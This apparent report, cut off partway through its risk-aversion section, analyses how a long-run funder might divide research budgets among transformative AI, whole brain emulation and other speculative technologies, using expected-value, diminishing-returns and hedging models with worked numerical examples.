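# Dividing Research Effort among Advanced AI, Whole Brain Emulation and Other Long-Run Technologies

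## The question and the technologies it concerns

A research funder that cares about the long run has to divide a fixed budget among technologies that do not exist yet. Advanced AI draws most of the attention, but researchers have also proposed running a scanned human brain as software, raising human intelligence by biological means, connecting brains to computers, and manufacturing goods molecule by molecule. Any of these could transform the world, and nobody knows which will come first or when. Money spent preparing for a technology may achieve nothing if the technology never arrives, or if it arrives after another has already transformed the world. Spreading the budget over all of them leaves only part of it for the one that matters.

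A *path* here means a technology that could by itself transform the world. A *scenario* describes a future in which a given path arrives first or at a given time. AI arriving in 2030 and AI arriving in 2060 are two scenarios on the same path, and a funder may want to respond to them quite differently.

### The paths

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. The term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy used it for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that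 matches people at most intellectual work), because a system could have effects on that scale while lacking many human abilities. Readers tended to underestimate how large a change the phrase meant, so Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or either world war.

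The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that even AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs would not necessarily cause a change of that size, and that nobody has specified what such a change would consist of. Two forecasters can therefore expect similar AI systems but give different probabilities for transformative AI.

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing mind. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the process into three steps. Technicians would first preserve a brain, slice it and image it in fine detail. Software would then turn the images into a model by tracing the neurons, finding the synapses that connect them and estimating how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model together with a simulated body and surroundings. Most participants at the 2007 workshop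 behind that roadmap thought the model would have to track individual neurons and perhaps their internal chemistry, which requires images at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The method is attractive because engineers would not need to know how a brain produces intelligence, only what its parts are and the local rules by which they affect one another.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a diary to illustrate the difference between emulating a person and imitating their behaviour. A language model trained on a person's diary can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory itself, or report that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues also add a step to the older list: recording activity in living brains,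 because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the neurons behave. Writers on the subject sometimes call an emulated person an em. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Biological enhancement means raising human intelligence through drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. It would transform the world indirectly, by producing people who do better research on everything else. Methods that act on embryos are slow even if laboratory progress is fast, because a child takes about twenty-five years to become a working researcher.

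A brain-computer interface is a device that reads or stimulates activity in neurons. Existing implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. The transformative version would let a healthy person think together with a computer, or with other people, much faster than speech and typing allow.

Molecular manufacturing uses molecule-sized machines to build products by placing reactive molecules exactly where a design calls for them. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Unlike the other four paths, it does not directly create or improve intelligence. It is both promising and dangerous because it might make almost anything cheaply, including weapons and computers.

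The borders between these technologies are partly a matter of convention. Some authors count emulation as a kind of AI, since an emulation is software with human-level abilities. This report treats the two separately because designing an AI system requires different research from copying a person's brain into software.

### Study, protective and promotional effort

"Working on emulation" can mean several things. One is study, which means analysing a scenario. For example, in a proposal on Open Philanthropy's website, the economist Robin Hanson offered to spend three years working out what would probably happen if AI grew out of a fairly steady accumulation of software, with many competing parties and no single winner. He planned to predict outcomes, not recommend policies.

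Protective effort is work that makes a scenario go better if that scenario happens. For example, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.

Promotional effort makes a technology arrive sooner. For example, Todd Huffman and Andrew Payne founded E11 Bio in 2021 to build tools for mapping whole brains, beginning with the mouse, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. Neuroscientists have many other uses for such maps, but making them cheaper also brings whole brain emulation nearer.

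The argument for spreading effort across technologies is stronger for studying scenarios than for protective work. A few months of study may be enough to find the main features of a scenario nobody has examined, and if the scenario never happens, little is lost beyond the analyst's time. Protective work often needs a laboratory or a trained team before it produces anything, so dividing a budget among many projects may leave each with too little to be useful. Protective work may also have to be finished before the technology arrives.

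Promoting a technology raises a different difficulty, because it changes the probabilities that the funder is trying to hedge against. A funder that promotes five paths as insurance speeds up all five, including any that are dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research leading to emulation will probably harm humanity, even though it regards a finished emulation as, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned AGI. Someone who accepts that argument could still fund a study of what a world with emulations would be like.

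A single grant can be both protective and promotional. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* sought proposals on brain-computer interfaces and low-fidelity brain emulations as approaches to AI alignment. This funding is protective with respect to AI, but it also promotes the other two technologies.

### What another grant is worth

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A *prior* is the probability that a funder gives a scenario before weighing specific evidence about it. *Marginal value* is the value that the next unit of effort adds, as distinct from the average value of all the effort so far. Work on a scenario has *diminishing returns* when each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.

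Suppose a funder has four equal grants to make and considers only two scenarios. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will arrive first and a 30 per cent chance that emulation will. The figures in this example are invented.

| Grant on the same path | Value if that path arrives first | Expected value if spent on AI | Expected value if spent on emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 30 |
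| Second | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Third | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Fourth | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Putting all four grants into AI yields 140, and an even split yields 150. Three grants for AI and one for emulation yield 156, the highest total, because a fourth AI grant would add only 14 while a first emulation grant adds 30. So emulation gets a quarter of the money even though the funder thinks it is the much less likely scenario.

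That result depends on every number in the table. If the prior for AI rises above five in six, the funder does best to put everything into AI. If each grant were worth 100 regardless of how many came before, the funder would do best to spend the whole budget on AI at any probability above one half. The two paths also have equal *leverage* in the table, meaning the expected effect of a unit of effort if a given scenario happens. If emulation work had half the leverage, its first grant would be worth 15, barely more than the 14 from a fourth grant on AI.

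Returns to research diminish for at least two reasons, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One is "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas early, so the remaining ones take more work. The paper cites an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technological progress kept roughly the same pace. The other is "stepping on toes", in which people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. On what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a conservative estimate, a hundredfold increase in research effort over one year would speed research up only about thirtyfold in that year.

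Fishing out depends on all the work ever done in a field, while stepping on toes depends on how many people work in it now, so a funder needs different facts to judge each effect. A field that was busy decades ago and has since gone quiet suffers from fishing out but hardly at all from stepping on toes. Both estimates describe research in general, and a very young field might even have rising returns for a while, as its first members train others and agree on what the problems are.

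Nobody can draw up a table like the one above for a real field, so funders use *neglectedness*, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to others, as a stand-in for marginal value. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares two diseases. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives about a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or some twelve times as much per death. If returns diminish in the same way for both, the next dollar does more against tuberculosis. But a field can also be small because nobody has a promising idea for it, so Coefficient Giving weighs neglectedness together with the size of a problem and the chance of making progress on it. Over the past decade, it has shifted weight towards size.

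### How one path changes the others

The table treats AI and emulation as rivals in a race that one of them wins, but the technologies also affect one another's development. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that molecular nanotechnology would speed up emulation, that AI might overtake it, and that partial results from brain modelling would help AI and brain-computer interfaces.

AI has the widest effect of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and anything that researchers can simulate to advance fastest, and slow or expensive experiments to hold back drug development and high-energy physics.

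Emulation involves both sorts of work. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates how long emulation would take if AGI already existed. Reconstructing the wiring from images, for years the most expensive part of brain mapping, would become almost free. The physical steps would remain: chemical preparation of the tissue takes several weeks, researchers would have to find out how neurons change as they learn, and a prudent team would complete at least one mouse brain before destroying a human one. The estimate is six months if nearly everything goes right, and quite possibly more than twelve. These are one author's rough calculations, made with the help of an AI model, and they assume spending of about $10 billion. They do show how a technology could fail to arrive before AI and still arrive soon afterwards.

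The question "How likely is emulation?" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean whether emulation will ever happen, whether it will happen before transformative AI, or whether it will happen soon enough after AI to affect how things turn out. The probabilities that each path arrives *first* add up to at most 100 per cent. If a funder's table instead uses the probabilities that each arrives *eventually*, the total can exceed 100 per cent, because futures in which two paths arrive are counted twice.

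A technology that arrives after advanced AI can still matter, but arriving second changes what is worth doing beforehand. Rules about the rights of ems, for example, would matter just as much if AI had come a year earlier, but by then AI systems might draft them better than anyone can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems for later AI to solve, but not those that arise before such help exists or those where the opportunity to act closes early. Enhancement through embryos is in a harder position, because the people it produces will have been too young to contribute if transformative AI arrives within twenty years.

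### One donor and a whole community

Now suppose that other funders have already paid for three AI grants and none for emulation. A donor with one grant to give compares 14 with 30 and gives it to emulation. She agrees with everyone else that AI is more than twice as likely to come first, and that funders as a group should spend three times as much on AI as on emulation. Her grant brings the total to that ratio. If she had split her own money three to one, the total would still have been weighted too heavily toward AI.

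Her reasoning works less well when other donors reason the same way at the same time. If three such donors each fund emulation without consulting one another, their grants add 30, 15 and 9. The third would have added 14 if it had gone to AI. In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson argued about both the individual choice and the overall division. He defended his own work on emulation by pointing out how few people shared it, and he argued that total attention should be spread more evenly across scenarios than their probabilities are. Anders Sandberg's reply, *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, modelled the division of an entire budget and broadly supported his position.

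A funder large enough to use up the best opportunities as it spends has to consider how the value of further grants diminishes, not only the value of the next one. Coefficient Giving, which expected in 2026 to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and the growth of those fields, is one such funder. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. A smaller funder can specialise. The founders of Astera, which supports ambitious science and technology, tried many directions for five years before *Program Update* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) announced that they would concentrate on two. Specialising lets a small staff know its field well, and it does little harm as long as others cover the rest.

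No one is in charge of how a community divides its research effort among these technologies. The division results from many separate decisions, and each donor has to guess how the others will respond to hers. If her grant for emulation leads another funder to drop its own emulation programme and move the money to AI, she has in effect funded AI.

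## Mathematical models of dividing a fixed budget among scenarios

In the example of the four grants, emulation had a 30 per cent chance of arriving first and received a quarter of the money, so the best division roughly followed the probabilities. In 2016 Robin Hanson argued for a more even division of attention. People kept telling him that he had studied the wrong scenario in *The Age of Em*, his recent book about a world in which emulations arrive before any other human-level AI. He replied in *Idea Talkers Clump*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that because of diminishing returns, well over 1 per cent of thinkers should study emulation even if it were only 1 per cent as likely as ordinary AI.

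Hanson soon retracted the general claim in a note added to the post. The note credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with reminding him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best division is exactly proportional to probability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that effort should roughly follow probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wanted that adjustment to stay tentative because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until someone has explored it, and because the estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities.

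Diminishing returns are thus compatible with both of Hanson's positions. The choice between them depends on how fast returns diminish and how good the probability estimates are.

### Sandberg's simulations

Anders Sandberg's reply to Hanson, *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, models a funder dividing one unit of effort among N scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. Scenario i has probability Pᵢ and receives aᵢ of the effort. If scenario j happens, the funder gets a value of √aⱼ, and the effort on every other scenario is worth nothing. Quadrupling the effort on a scenario therefore only doubles the value the funder gets if it happens.

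Sandberg compares divisions in which aᵢ, the effort given to scenario i, is proportional to Pᵢ^α, where Pᵢ is the scenario's probability. An α of 0 splits effort evenly, an α of 1 splits it in proportion to probability, and an α above 1 gives the likeliest scenarios more than a proportional share. He draws the probabilities at random many times and averages the results.

Sandberg begins with a funder who knows the true probabilities. With two scenarios, an even split always yields 1/√2, or about 0.71, and favouring the likelier scenario raises the average to about 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim, and Sandberg admits that it fits neither Hanson's intuitions nor his own. In the opposite case, the funder's estimates are unrelated to the true probabilities. An even split is then best, because the estimates give no reason to favour any scenario.

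The model is simple enough to solve without simulation. These are the exact or nearly exact averages for four divisions:

| Division of effort | 2 scenarios, probabilities known | 100 scenarios, probabilities known | 2 scenarios, estimates pure noise | 100 scenarios, estimates pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (α = 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Proportional (α = 1) | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
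| Proportional to the square (α = 2) | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Everything on the likeliest | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When the probabilities are known, the best exponent is 2, but the proportional rule does almost as well. With 100 scenarios, spending the whole budget on the most likely one does worse than splitting it evenly, because even that scenario usually has only about a 5 per cent chance. The proportional rule also loses little when the estimates turn out to be worthless, so it is a reasonable choice for a funder who has no idea how good its estimates are.

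Sandberg models partial knowledge by assuming the funder sees βPᵢ + (1 − β)Qᵢ, where Qᵢ is random noise and β is the weight of the true information. He finds that the best α is roughly 4β. When the estimate is half truth and half noise, the best α is about 2, the same as with full knowledge.

In Sandberg's last case, the funder can spend a share γ of the budget on estimating the probabilities, leaving 1 − γ for the scenarios. He sets β = √(γ/N)/C, where C measures how hard it is to learn the probabilities. With 100 scenarios and C = 0.01, spending 1 per cent of the budget brings β to 1, which means complete knowledge. With C = 1, even the whole budget would bring β only to 0.1. Sandberg calls learning "surprisingly inefficient". A funder should spend only a little on estimating the probabilities if they are easy to learn, and should skip estimation and spread its effort evenly if they are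 very hard to learn.

That conclusion depends heavily on the number of scenarios. Complete knowledge raises the average value from 0.71 to 0.81 with two scenarios, and from 0.10 to 0.14 with a hundred. Value in this model grows with the square root of the remaining budget, so a funder who starts out knowing nothing could spend up to about a quarter of its budget on complete knowledge with two scenarios, or nearly half with a hundred, and still do better than by staying ignorant. In practice, no funder can buy complete knowledge of which technology will arrive first. The model also treats estimating a scenario's probability and studying the scenario as separate activities, though a person who works out what emulation requires learns something about both.

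### The general rule

The exponent of 2 comes entirely from the square root. More generally, the marginal value of effort a on a scenario can be modeled as proportional to a^(−η), where η is how steeply returns diminish. An η of 1/2 corresponds to Sandberg's square root, and an η of 1 to logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. Each scenario also has a factor sᵢ for its stakes, meaning how much the work matters if that scenario happens.

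At the best division, the last unit of effort has the same expected value in every scenario. If it did not, the funder could gain by moving a little effort from one scenario to another. So for every scenario that gets any effort,

pᵢ × sᵢ × aᵢ^(−η) = λ,

where λ is the same number throughout. Solving for aᵢ gives (pᵢsᵢ/λ)^(1/η), and the size of the budget fixes λ. Each scenario's share of the budget is therefore

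(pᵢsᵢ)^(1/η) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all scenarios.

Take three scenarios with equal stakes and invented probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent.

| Steepness | Share of first scenario | Share of second | Share of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 (square root) | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| η = 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but only the last division is more even than the probabilities. Hanson's original argument therefore holds only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically. The division in the earlier example stayed near the probabilities because its four grants were worth 100, 50, 30 and 20, close to the 100, 50, 33 and 25 that an η of 1 would give.

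A funder who is unsure of η can compare what different mistakes would cost. If η is 1/2 and the funder uses the division for η = 2, it needs about 31 per cent more money to do as well as it would have with the correct division. If η is 2 and it uses the division for η = 1/2, it needs nearly 28 times the money. The second figure is so much larger because, at η = 2, the first small amounts of work on each scenario are enormously valuable. This favours erring on the side of spreading the budget. However, the argument depends on the least plausible part of the curve, since no real project has unlimited marginal value as its budget approaches zero.

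This rule can also be used to calculate the size of Hanson's "kicker". If the third scenario has ten times the stakes of the others, its share rises from 2 to 17 per cent when η is 1. When η is 1/2, its share rises almost a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 4.7 per cent, because the rule squares the stakes along with the probability. Overestimating the stakes by a factor of two would then inflate the scenario's weight by a factor of four, so his caution about unexplored scenarios is most useful where returns diminish slowly.

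*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) considers the same problem for a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. Only the bet on the winner pays, and she may value each further dollar less than the one before. If the bookmaker offers the same odds on every horse, her best bets follow the 1/η rule exactly. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, she should bet in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, whatever the odds.

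The surprising irrelevance of the odds also matters for research. Odds resemble the *productivity* of effort, meaning how much progress a researcher makes in a year, while stakes are how much that progress is worth. With logarithmic returns, a scenario that matters twice as much should get twice the weight, but one on which researchers work twice as fast should get no extra weight, because the faster work adds a fixed bonus and leaves the value of the next unit of effort unchanged. With η = 1/2, doubling productivity doubles a scenario's weight. With η = 2, it lowers the weight, because researchers reach the point of small gains sooner. A funder who hears that a field is "tractable" needs to know which case applies.

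Bleuler and colleagues also let the gambler keep some cash. If the odds are so poor that covering every horse would lose money, she should hold some back and bet only on horses whose chance of winning, multiplied by their odds, exceeds a cut-off. Cash is worth the same whichever horse wins, which makes it similar to research that would help in every scenario, such as better forecasting methods. By analogy, if such research covers all the scenarios more cheaply than separate projects would, a funder should pay for some of it and drop specialised projects on the least promising scenarios.

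### How steeply do returns diminish?

Cotton-Barratt makes a general case for an η of about 1, which he calls the law of logarithmic returns. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that researchers disagree about whether the exhaustion of easy discoveries fully explains it.

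His explanation is that the problems in a field differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take between 1 and 10 units of effort to solve as problems that take between 10 and 100, and that the harder ones are worth no more on average. Solving the second group then takes ten times as much effort as the first and brings the same benefit. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt finds that this holds approximately whether researchers choose the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort or start with the easiest.

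It holds less well if researchers work on all the problems at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Doubling the total investment from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the marginal value by a factor of only 1.4, giving an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9 and η is about 0.9. Marginal value falls more slowly with the shorter list because researchers are running out of other problems that would draw away their effort. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, because mature fields usually generate more questions than they resolve. He also excludes fields in which one discovery outweighs all the others, since their returns come in a single jump.

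Other measurements give lower values of η. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. In another post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that a huge workforce of ems would not produce other forms of AI overnight, Hanson says that where people have measured how research progress varies with the number of researchers, it "looks more like a square root dependence". A square-root relation would count against his own claim about spreading attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort within a year speeds research up about thirtyfold implies an η of only about 0.26.

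These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the last one measures stepping on toes, whereas Rescher's observation concerns fishing out, and the two effects can operate together. If progress grows with the logarithm of all the useful work done so far, and duplication makes useful work grow more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Duplication changes how much progress each doubling of researchers adds, but η stays at 1. For a long programme of research, I would not be surprised by any value of η between 1/2 and 1, but the case for a typical value above 1 is weak.

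Different paths may also have different values of η. Suppose AI research has logarithmic returns and a 90 per cent chance of mattering, while emulation research is young enough to have square-root returns and has a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that one unit of effort is defined so that both paths have the same marginal value at that level if their scenarios happen. With a budget of 10 units, the best division gives emulation one unit. With 190 units, it gives emulation 100, because emulation's returns diminish more slowly. The second figure is doubtful, however, because emulation research would no longer be young after receiving that much funding, so the assumption of square-root returns may not hold.

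### When effort runs out of things to do

Returns diminish faster than logarithmically when there is a ceiling on what the work can achieve, as there can be when studying a scenario. Hanson says in the *Overcoming Bias* post that he saw sharply diminishing returns even while working on his own book.

The mathematics of this case comes from the Second World War, when US Navy analysts worked out how to divide limited search effort among areas of sea when they had only probabilities for a submarine's position. The search can succeed only in the area where the submarine is, just as a funder's work pays off only in the scenario that happens. In a common version, y units of effort in the right area find the target with probability 1 − e^(−y). This probability is 63 per cent for one unit and approaches 1 as effort increases.

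Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, explains the solution in terms of each place's attractiveness, which is the probability that the target is there multiplied by the extra chance of detection from another unit of effort. The searcher starts with the most attractive place and keeps lowering the standard that a place must meet until the effort runs out. Places that never meet the standard get no effort. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives an example with two areas that have probabilities p and 1 − p of containing the target. The searcher puts the first ln(p/(1 − p)) units of effort into the likelier area and splits the rest evenly between the two.

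Applied to the probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the same method gives divisions that depend on the size of the budget.

| Total effort | Share of first scenario | Share of second | Share of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 44% | 32% | 25% |

A small funder acting alone should put all its money into one scenario, and a very large one should spread its money much more evenly than in proportion to the scenarios' probabilities. The steepness now equals the effort already spent on a scenario instead of staying constant, so it exceeds 1 after the first unit.

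The table supports Hanson only once work on the leading scenario has achieved nearly all it can. That scenario's share drops below 90 per cent when total effort passes about 3, and by then work on it has achieved 93 per cent of its maximum. Research on a narrow question might reach that point after a few good books. Someone who thinks AI alignment is still largely unsolved cannot use this argument to justify moving money for protective work away from AI.

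### What poor knowledge changes

Sandberg sided with Hanson on the grounds that nobody knows the probabilities. This is a better argument than diminishing returns, but uncertainty about a probability does not by itself make the best division more even. The expected value of a division is the sum of pᵢsᵢv(aᵢ), where v is the value of the effort, and this sum is linear in the probabilities. The funder therefore needs only the *posterior mean* of each probability, which is its average after the funder has weighed the evidence. A funder who is confident that emulation has an 8 per cent chance should use 8 per cent in the formula, and so should a funder who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 or 15 per cent.

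Correcting for estimation error makes the division more even, because extreme estimates tend to be too extreme. Suppose forecasters estimate the probabilities of many scenarios with some random error. The scenarios with the highest and lowest estimates will include a disproportionate number whose errors pushed them outwards, so their true probabilities lie, on average, nearer the middle. Shrinking each estimate towards the prior mean corrects for this. In the simplest case, the corrected estimate is w times the original estimate plus (1 − w) times the prior mean, where w is the variance of the true probabilities divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, w is one half.

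Suppose the estimates are again 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the prior is one third for each, and w is one half. The corrected probabilities are about 62, 21 and 18 per cent.

| Steepness | Division using the raw estimates | Division after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | 99.2 / 0.8 / 0.05 | 84 / 9 / 7 |
| η = 1 | 90 / 8 / 2 | 62 / 21 / 18 |
| η = 2 | 69 / 21 / 10 | 47 / 27 / 25 |

Even with square-root returns, the first scenario now gets less than the 90 per cent that the raw estimate gave it. Hanson's advice can therefore be right for someone who takes probabilities straight from a survey but wrong for someone who has already corrected them, because applying it after a full correction counts the same uncertainty twice. Bleuler and colleagues prove that a gambler who receives a tip before a race should likewise apply the 1/η rule to her probabilities given the tip, and that the tip can never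 lower the best result she can expect on average.

Shrinkage also explains Sandberg's results. If the estimates are pure noise, the posterior mean is the prior, which is equal for all his scenarios, so an even split is best for any η above zero. His formula α ≈ 4β needs a correction, though. At β = 1, the funder sees the true probabilities and calculus gives α = 2, but the formula gives 4. The formula is exact at β = 1/2, where the true probabilities and the noise come from the same distribution and have equal weight. The posterior mean of either is then their average, which is the estimate itself, so the square-root rule applies directly to the estimate.

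The line 4β thus fits at β = 0 and β = 1/2 but cannot continue to β = 1. With two scenarios, the best α is above 2 when β is between 1/2 and 1, and returns to 2 at β = 1. Mixing in noise pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. When β is above 1/2, it pulls them further than the remaining uncertainty justifies, so the funder has to undo part of the effect. A half-informed funder uses the same exponent as a fully informed one but divides its budget more evenly, because its estimates are flatter. If the true probability is 90 per cent and the noise happens to be 50 per cent, the funder sees 70 per cent and gives the likelier scenario 84 per cent of its budget, compared with 99 per cent if it had known the truth.

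For the case where information costs money, Sandberg's post uses an exponent equal to √2β, which does not follow from 4β. His curves for that case probably somewhat understate how much learning helps.

This leaves open what the estimates should shrink towards. Giving every scenario an equal prior makes the result depend on how the scenarios are divided, so it is less neutral than it sounds. If the list replaces "AI" with "AI by 2040" and "AI after 2040", AI gets two shares instead of one. The 1/η rule has a similar weakness even when the probabilities are certain. Splitting the 90 per cent scenario into two of 45 per cent, with work on one useless for the other, raises their combined share from 69 to 76 per cent when η is 2, and lowers it from 99.2 to 98.3 per cent when η is 1/2. The total stays the same only under the proportional rule, which is a practical reason to use that rule when the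 boundaries between scenarios are unclear.

A funder must also decide how to combine forecasts that disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives AI and emulation chances of 90 and 10 per cent, and another gives each 50 per cent. A funder with square-root returns can average the forecasts to 70 and 30 per cent, then give AI 84 per cent of the money. It can instead find the best division under each forecast and average those, which gives AI 74 per cent. Averaging the forecasts gives the higher expected value if the funder believes the 70 and 30 per cent chances (0.762 against 0.756), but averaging the divisions does better if emulation arrives first. Hong shows that in a search, too, a plan based on a combined prior can do worse than a combination of separate plans, judged by the target's actual location. Under logarithmic returns, the two procedures give the same division.

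### Minimum effort and increasing returns

The models so far assume that the first unit of effort on a scenario is worth at least as much as any later one. But the first unit is often worth nothing, as when a project needs a laboratory or a trained team before it can produce anything. In his 2016 post, Hanson considered such a "critical threshold of productivity" and said he saw little evidence of one in the study of future scenarios.

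Adding an entry cost to Sandberg's model can make it best to fund only some of the scenarios. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios, and the first 5 per cent of the budget spent on any one of them achieves nothing. The best plan is to fund any ten of them, with half the budget going on entry costs. If there are only two scenarios, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, the funder should drop the less likely one once the entry cost exceeds about 13 per cent of the budget. If the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, it should do so once the entry cost exceeds 1.2 per cent.

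The threshold for studying a scenario may be as low as a single book. Hanson told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that his scenario may not happen, but that the future might be important enough to merit a hundred books exploring different scenarios. If one book is the threshold and a community can produce a hundred, the proportional rule covers scenarios down to a probability of about 1 per cent. A community that can fund only five research teams can go down only to about 20 per cent, unless the teams share some of their work.

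The threshold for useful study may also be higher than one book. Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?*, a reply to Hanson by an ancient historian, argues that researchers gather around the same topics partly because they need critics, since people are bad at finding the flaws in their own ideas. In the less popular areas of ancient history, someone makes a serious contribution every twenty years or so, by which time the previous contributor may have forgotten the details and the one before that has retired. A lone expert on a scenario may therefore produce a detailed analysis that nobody has checked. The need for critics is a good reason to want several people on a topic, but not to add a hundredth.

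If returns keep increasing across the whole budget, the funder should put everything into one scenario. Suppose two scenarios have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the value gained is the square of the share of the budget spent on the one that occurs. An even split then has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.6 for spending everything on the likelier scenario. Bleuler and colleagues find the same for a gambler whose satisfaction grows at least in proportion to her winnings. She bets everything on one horse and has nothing left if it loses.

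Most research probably has increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. A large funder can then choose a few scenarios and fund each of them past the stage of increasing returns. A donor with one grant may achieve nothing in an empty field unless other donors follow, even though the field's neglect makes it look attractive. She might do more good in a field where somebody else has already paid the entry cost.

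## Risk aversion and other reasons to hedge

When returns diminish, a funder that wants the highest expected value will often pay for work on several paths. A funder that hedges puts more money into preparing for an unlikely scenario than would maximize expected value, in order to do less badly if that scenario happens. A funder therefore needs a reason for caution to hedge, but not simply to fund several paths.

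### What a hedge costs

Suppose AI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving first and emulation has 10 per cent, and a funder that spends a share a of its budget on whichever path arrives first gets a value of √a. The 1/η rule then gives AI 98.8 per cent of the budget. The table compares that division with four more cautious ones.

| Share for AI | Expected value | Value if AI arrives first | Value if emulation arrives first |
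|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 0.906 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.900 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.885 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.829 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Raising emulation's share from 1.2 to 5 per cent as a small hedge doubles what the funder achieves if emulation arrives first, and lowers the expected value by less than 1 per cent. An even split lowers it by 22 per cent, and a funder that insisted on one would need 64 per cent more money to bring the expected value back to 0.906.

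A funder that wants to minimise its largest *regret* chooses the even split. Regret is the gap between what the funder achieves in a scenario and the most it could have achieved by preparing for that scenario alone. That maximum is 1 here. Under the division with the highest expected value, regret is below 0.01 if AI arrives first and 0.89 if emulation does. Moving money to emulation lowers the second figure and raises the first, so the larger regret is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at an even split, where regret is 0.29 in both scenarios.

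This rule, called minimax regret, does not use probabilities. It would still split the budget evenly if emulation had one chance in a thousand, and it would give a third of the budget to an added third path with one chance in a million. It does depend on the stakes. If work on AI mattered three times as much, AI would get 71 per cent. A different rule, making the worst result as good as possible, also splits the budget evenly when the stakes are equal. With the tripled stakes, however, it would give AI only 10 per cent, because a little money already achieves a lot there. A funder with any usable information about probabilities needs a better argument for hedging than either rule provides.

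### Risk in the world and risk in one's own contribution

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, for example $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. In the model above, risk aversion works like a higher η. A funder whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it achieves gives AI 90 per cent instead of 98.8, and a still more cautious funder might give 75.

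However, the model measures only what the funder's own work achieves, not how well the world goes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that risk aversion has quite different consequences depending on which the funder cares about.

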